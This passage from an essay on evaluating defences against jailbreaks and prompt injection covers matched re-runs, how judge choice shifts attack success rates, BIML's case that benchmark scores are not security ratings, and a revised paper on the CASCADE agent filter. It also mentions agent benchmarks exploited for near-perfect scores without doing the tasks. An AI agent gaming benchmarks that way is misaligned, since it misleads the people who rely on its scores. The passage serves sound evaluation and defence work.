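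Only claims 4 and 5 require a matched re-run. Claims 1 and 3 need only careful reporting of existing results, and claim 2 needs one extra run of the developer's own system. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, make a similar point about reporting results for several attack settings instead of one. Researchers have often already run several to choose which to report, so the main extra work is writing up the others.

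Loose rules also favour rich laboratories, which can test many versions of a system and publish the lowest rate. A small group that can't afford a re-run can still publish its code and its result for each goal, so that someone else can make the comparison. Until someone does, the group may have a better defence and be unable to prove it, which is a drawback of the strict rule.

Some people argue that a rough comparison is better than none. Results from Nguyen and colleagues partly support this. Averaging their eight attacks for each model gives these success rates under the three judges:

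| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Rubric judge | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

The models rank in the same order under all three judges. But if one team had published Llama 2's rate by phrase matching (44.8%) and another had published Vicuna's rate by the trained classifier (27.5%), a reader comparing the two figures would conclude that Vicuna was harder to attack, which is the opposite of the result under every judge. Rough comparisons are good enough for deciding which systems to test next, but not for telling buyers which one is better.

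### Whether any benchmark score can be a security rating

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research organisation, takes the stricter position in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that no existing tool measures the security of an AI system. Schneier (2026) passed the argument on to his readers in *On AI Security*.

The paper, by McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett, draws on the history of software security. In the late 1990s, companies treated penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, as a measure of security. McGraw calls it a "badness-ometer" because a successful break-in shows that the system is insecure, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the system is secure or the testers missed something. An attack success rate has the same limitation. If an attack meets 81 of 300 goals, the system has weaknesses, but a result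 of only 12 doesn't prove that it has few.

BIML also argues that benchmarks lose value once they are public, because developers can train on them. This applies directly to a defence trained on published attacks. BIML's other example is UC Berkeley research in which eight well-known agent benchmarks could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. This is less relevant here because the closest equivalent in a security benchmark is a system that refuses everything, which would show up in a utility figure.

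In its press release, BIML recommends using benchmarks only for "comparing models against each other on specific tasks" and never treating the scores as security ratings. Claim 4 is a comparison of that kind, but a score alone could never justify claim 5.

As an alternative, BIML recommends good assurance processes, such as controlling where training data comes from. The software industry moved in this direction with the Building Security In Maturity Model, a process-driven standard. A record of good processes can cover risks that no benchmark includes, but it doesn't show whether those processes worked. BIML's own priorities include finding out which activities reliably reduce risk, and that requires some measure of results. Attack success rates from matched tests are one possible measure.

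Many researchers besides BIML have criticised benchmarks, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark shortcomings. BIML is right that a score isn't a rating, and a buyer who treats 15.0% as one is mistaken. But the 12-point difference in the re-run is still a reason to prefer the new defence, alongside evidence about the rest of the product.

### Correcting a claim already published

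If the developer has already published the sentence about 82% fewer attacks, it should first find out which part is wrong. If someone miscounted the goals, the developer has to correct the figure. If only the comparison was unsound, the developer should withdraw it and keep the 4.0% figure with its conditions.

Saved responses make it much easier to correct a reported attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with these rates are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the researchers logged their experiments in great detail. A developer without those logs should withdraw the claim rather than try to adjust the number.

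CASCADE is a layered filter that protects agents from prompt injection and similar attacks (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). The first version of the paper reported that the filter wrongly flagged 6.06% of harmless requests and presented this as an improvement on another system's published rate of 91% to 97%, but the two teams had used different data.

In a later version with a new title, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say that they ran no outside system and that their comparison table "supports no claim of superiority". They also checked the saved decision for every request and found a bigger problem. Apart from rounding, the headline results in the first version match the later version's results for one set of rules running alone. Without the language model that reviews some requests, the multi-stage pipeline sent 68.5% of all requests to a human reviewer. It wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless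 requests if those referrals count as flags, and 1.51% if they don't.

They had no funding, and they say that none of the ten items on their reporting checklist requires an extra experiment. This is some evidence that a laboratory doesn't need to be rich to make careful claims.

A correction should appear where the original claim did, with a date and the old wording. Quietly editing the page would leave earlier readers with the wrong belief. The developer could write:

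> "Correction, [date]: We previously claimed on this page that our system had 82% fewer attacks than [published system]. That comparison was not valid because one test used a single static attempt per goal and the other allowed up to ten adaptive attempts. Our 4.0% result is unchanged. In a later matched re-run, attackers met 15.0% of goals against our defence and 27.0% against [published defence]."

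If the developer hasn't done a re-run, the notice should end after the 4.0%. A later result that favours the developer doesn't justify the original claim, so the notice should still say that the first comparison was invalid.

The developer also has to correct copies of the claim. For a preprint, that means posting a new version and mentioning the change in the abstract, since many people read only the abstract. Sales staff need new slides, and journalists who repeated the figure need the correction. The developer should also write to customers who received the claim before buying, and to the team whose system the claim made look worse.
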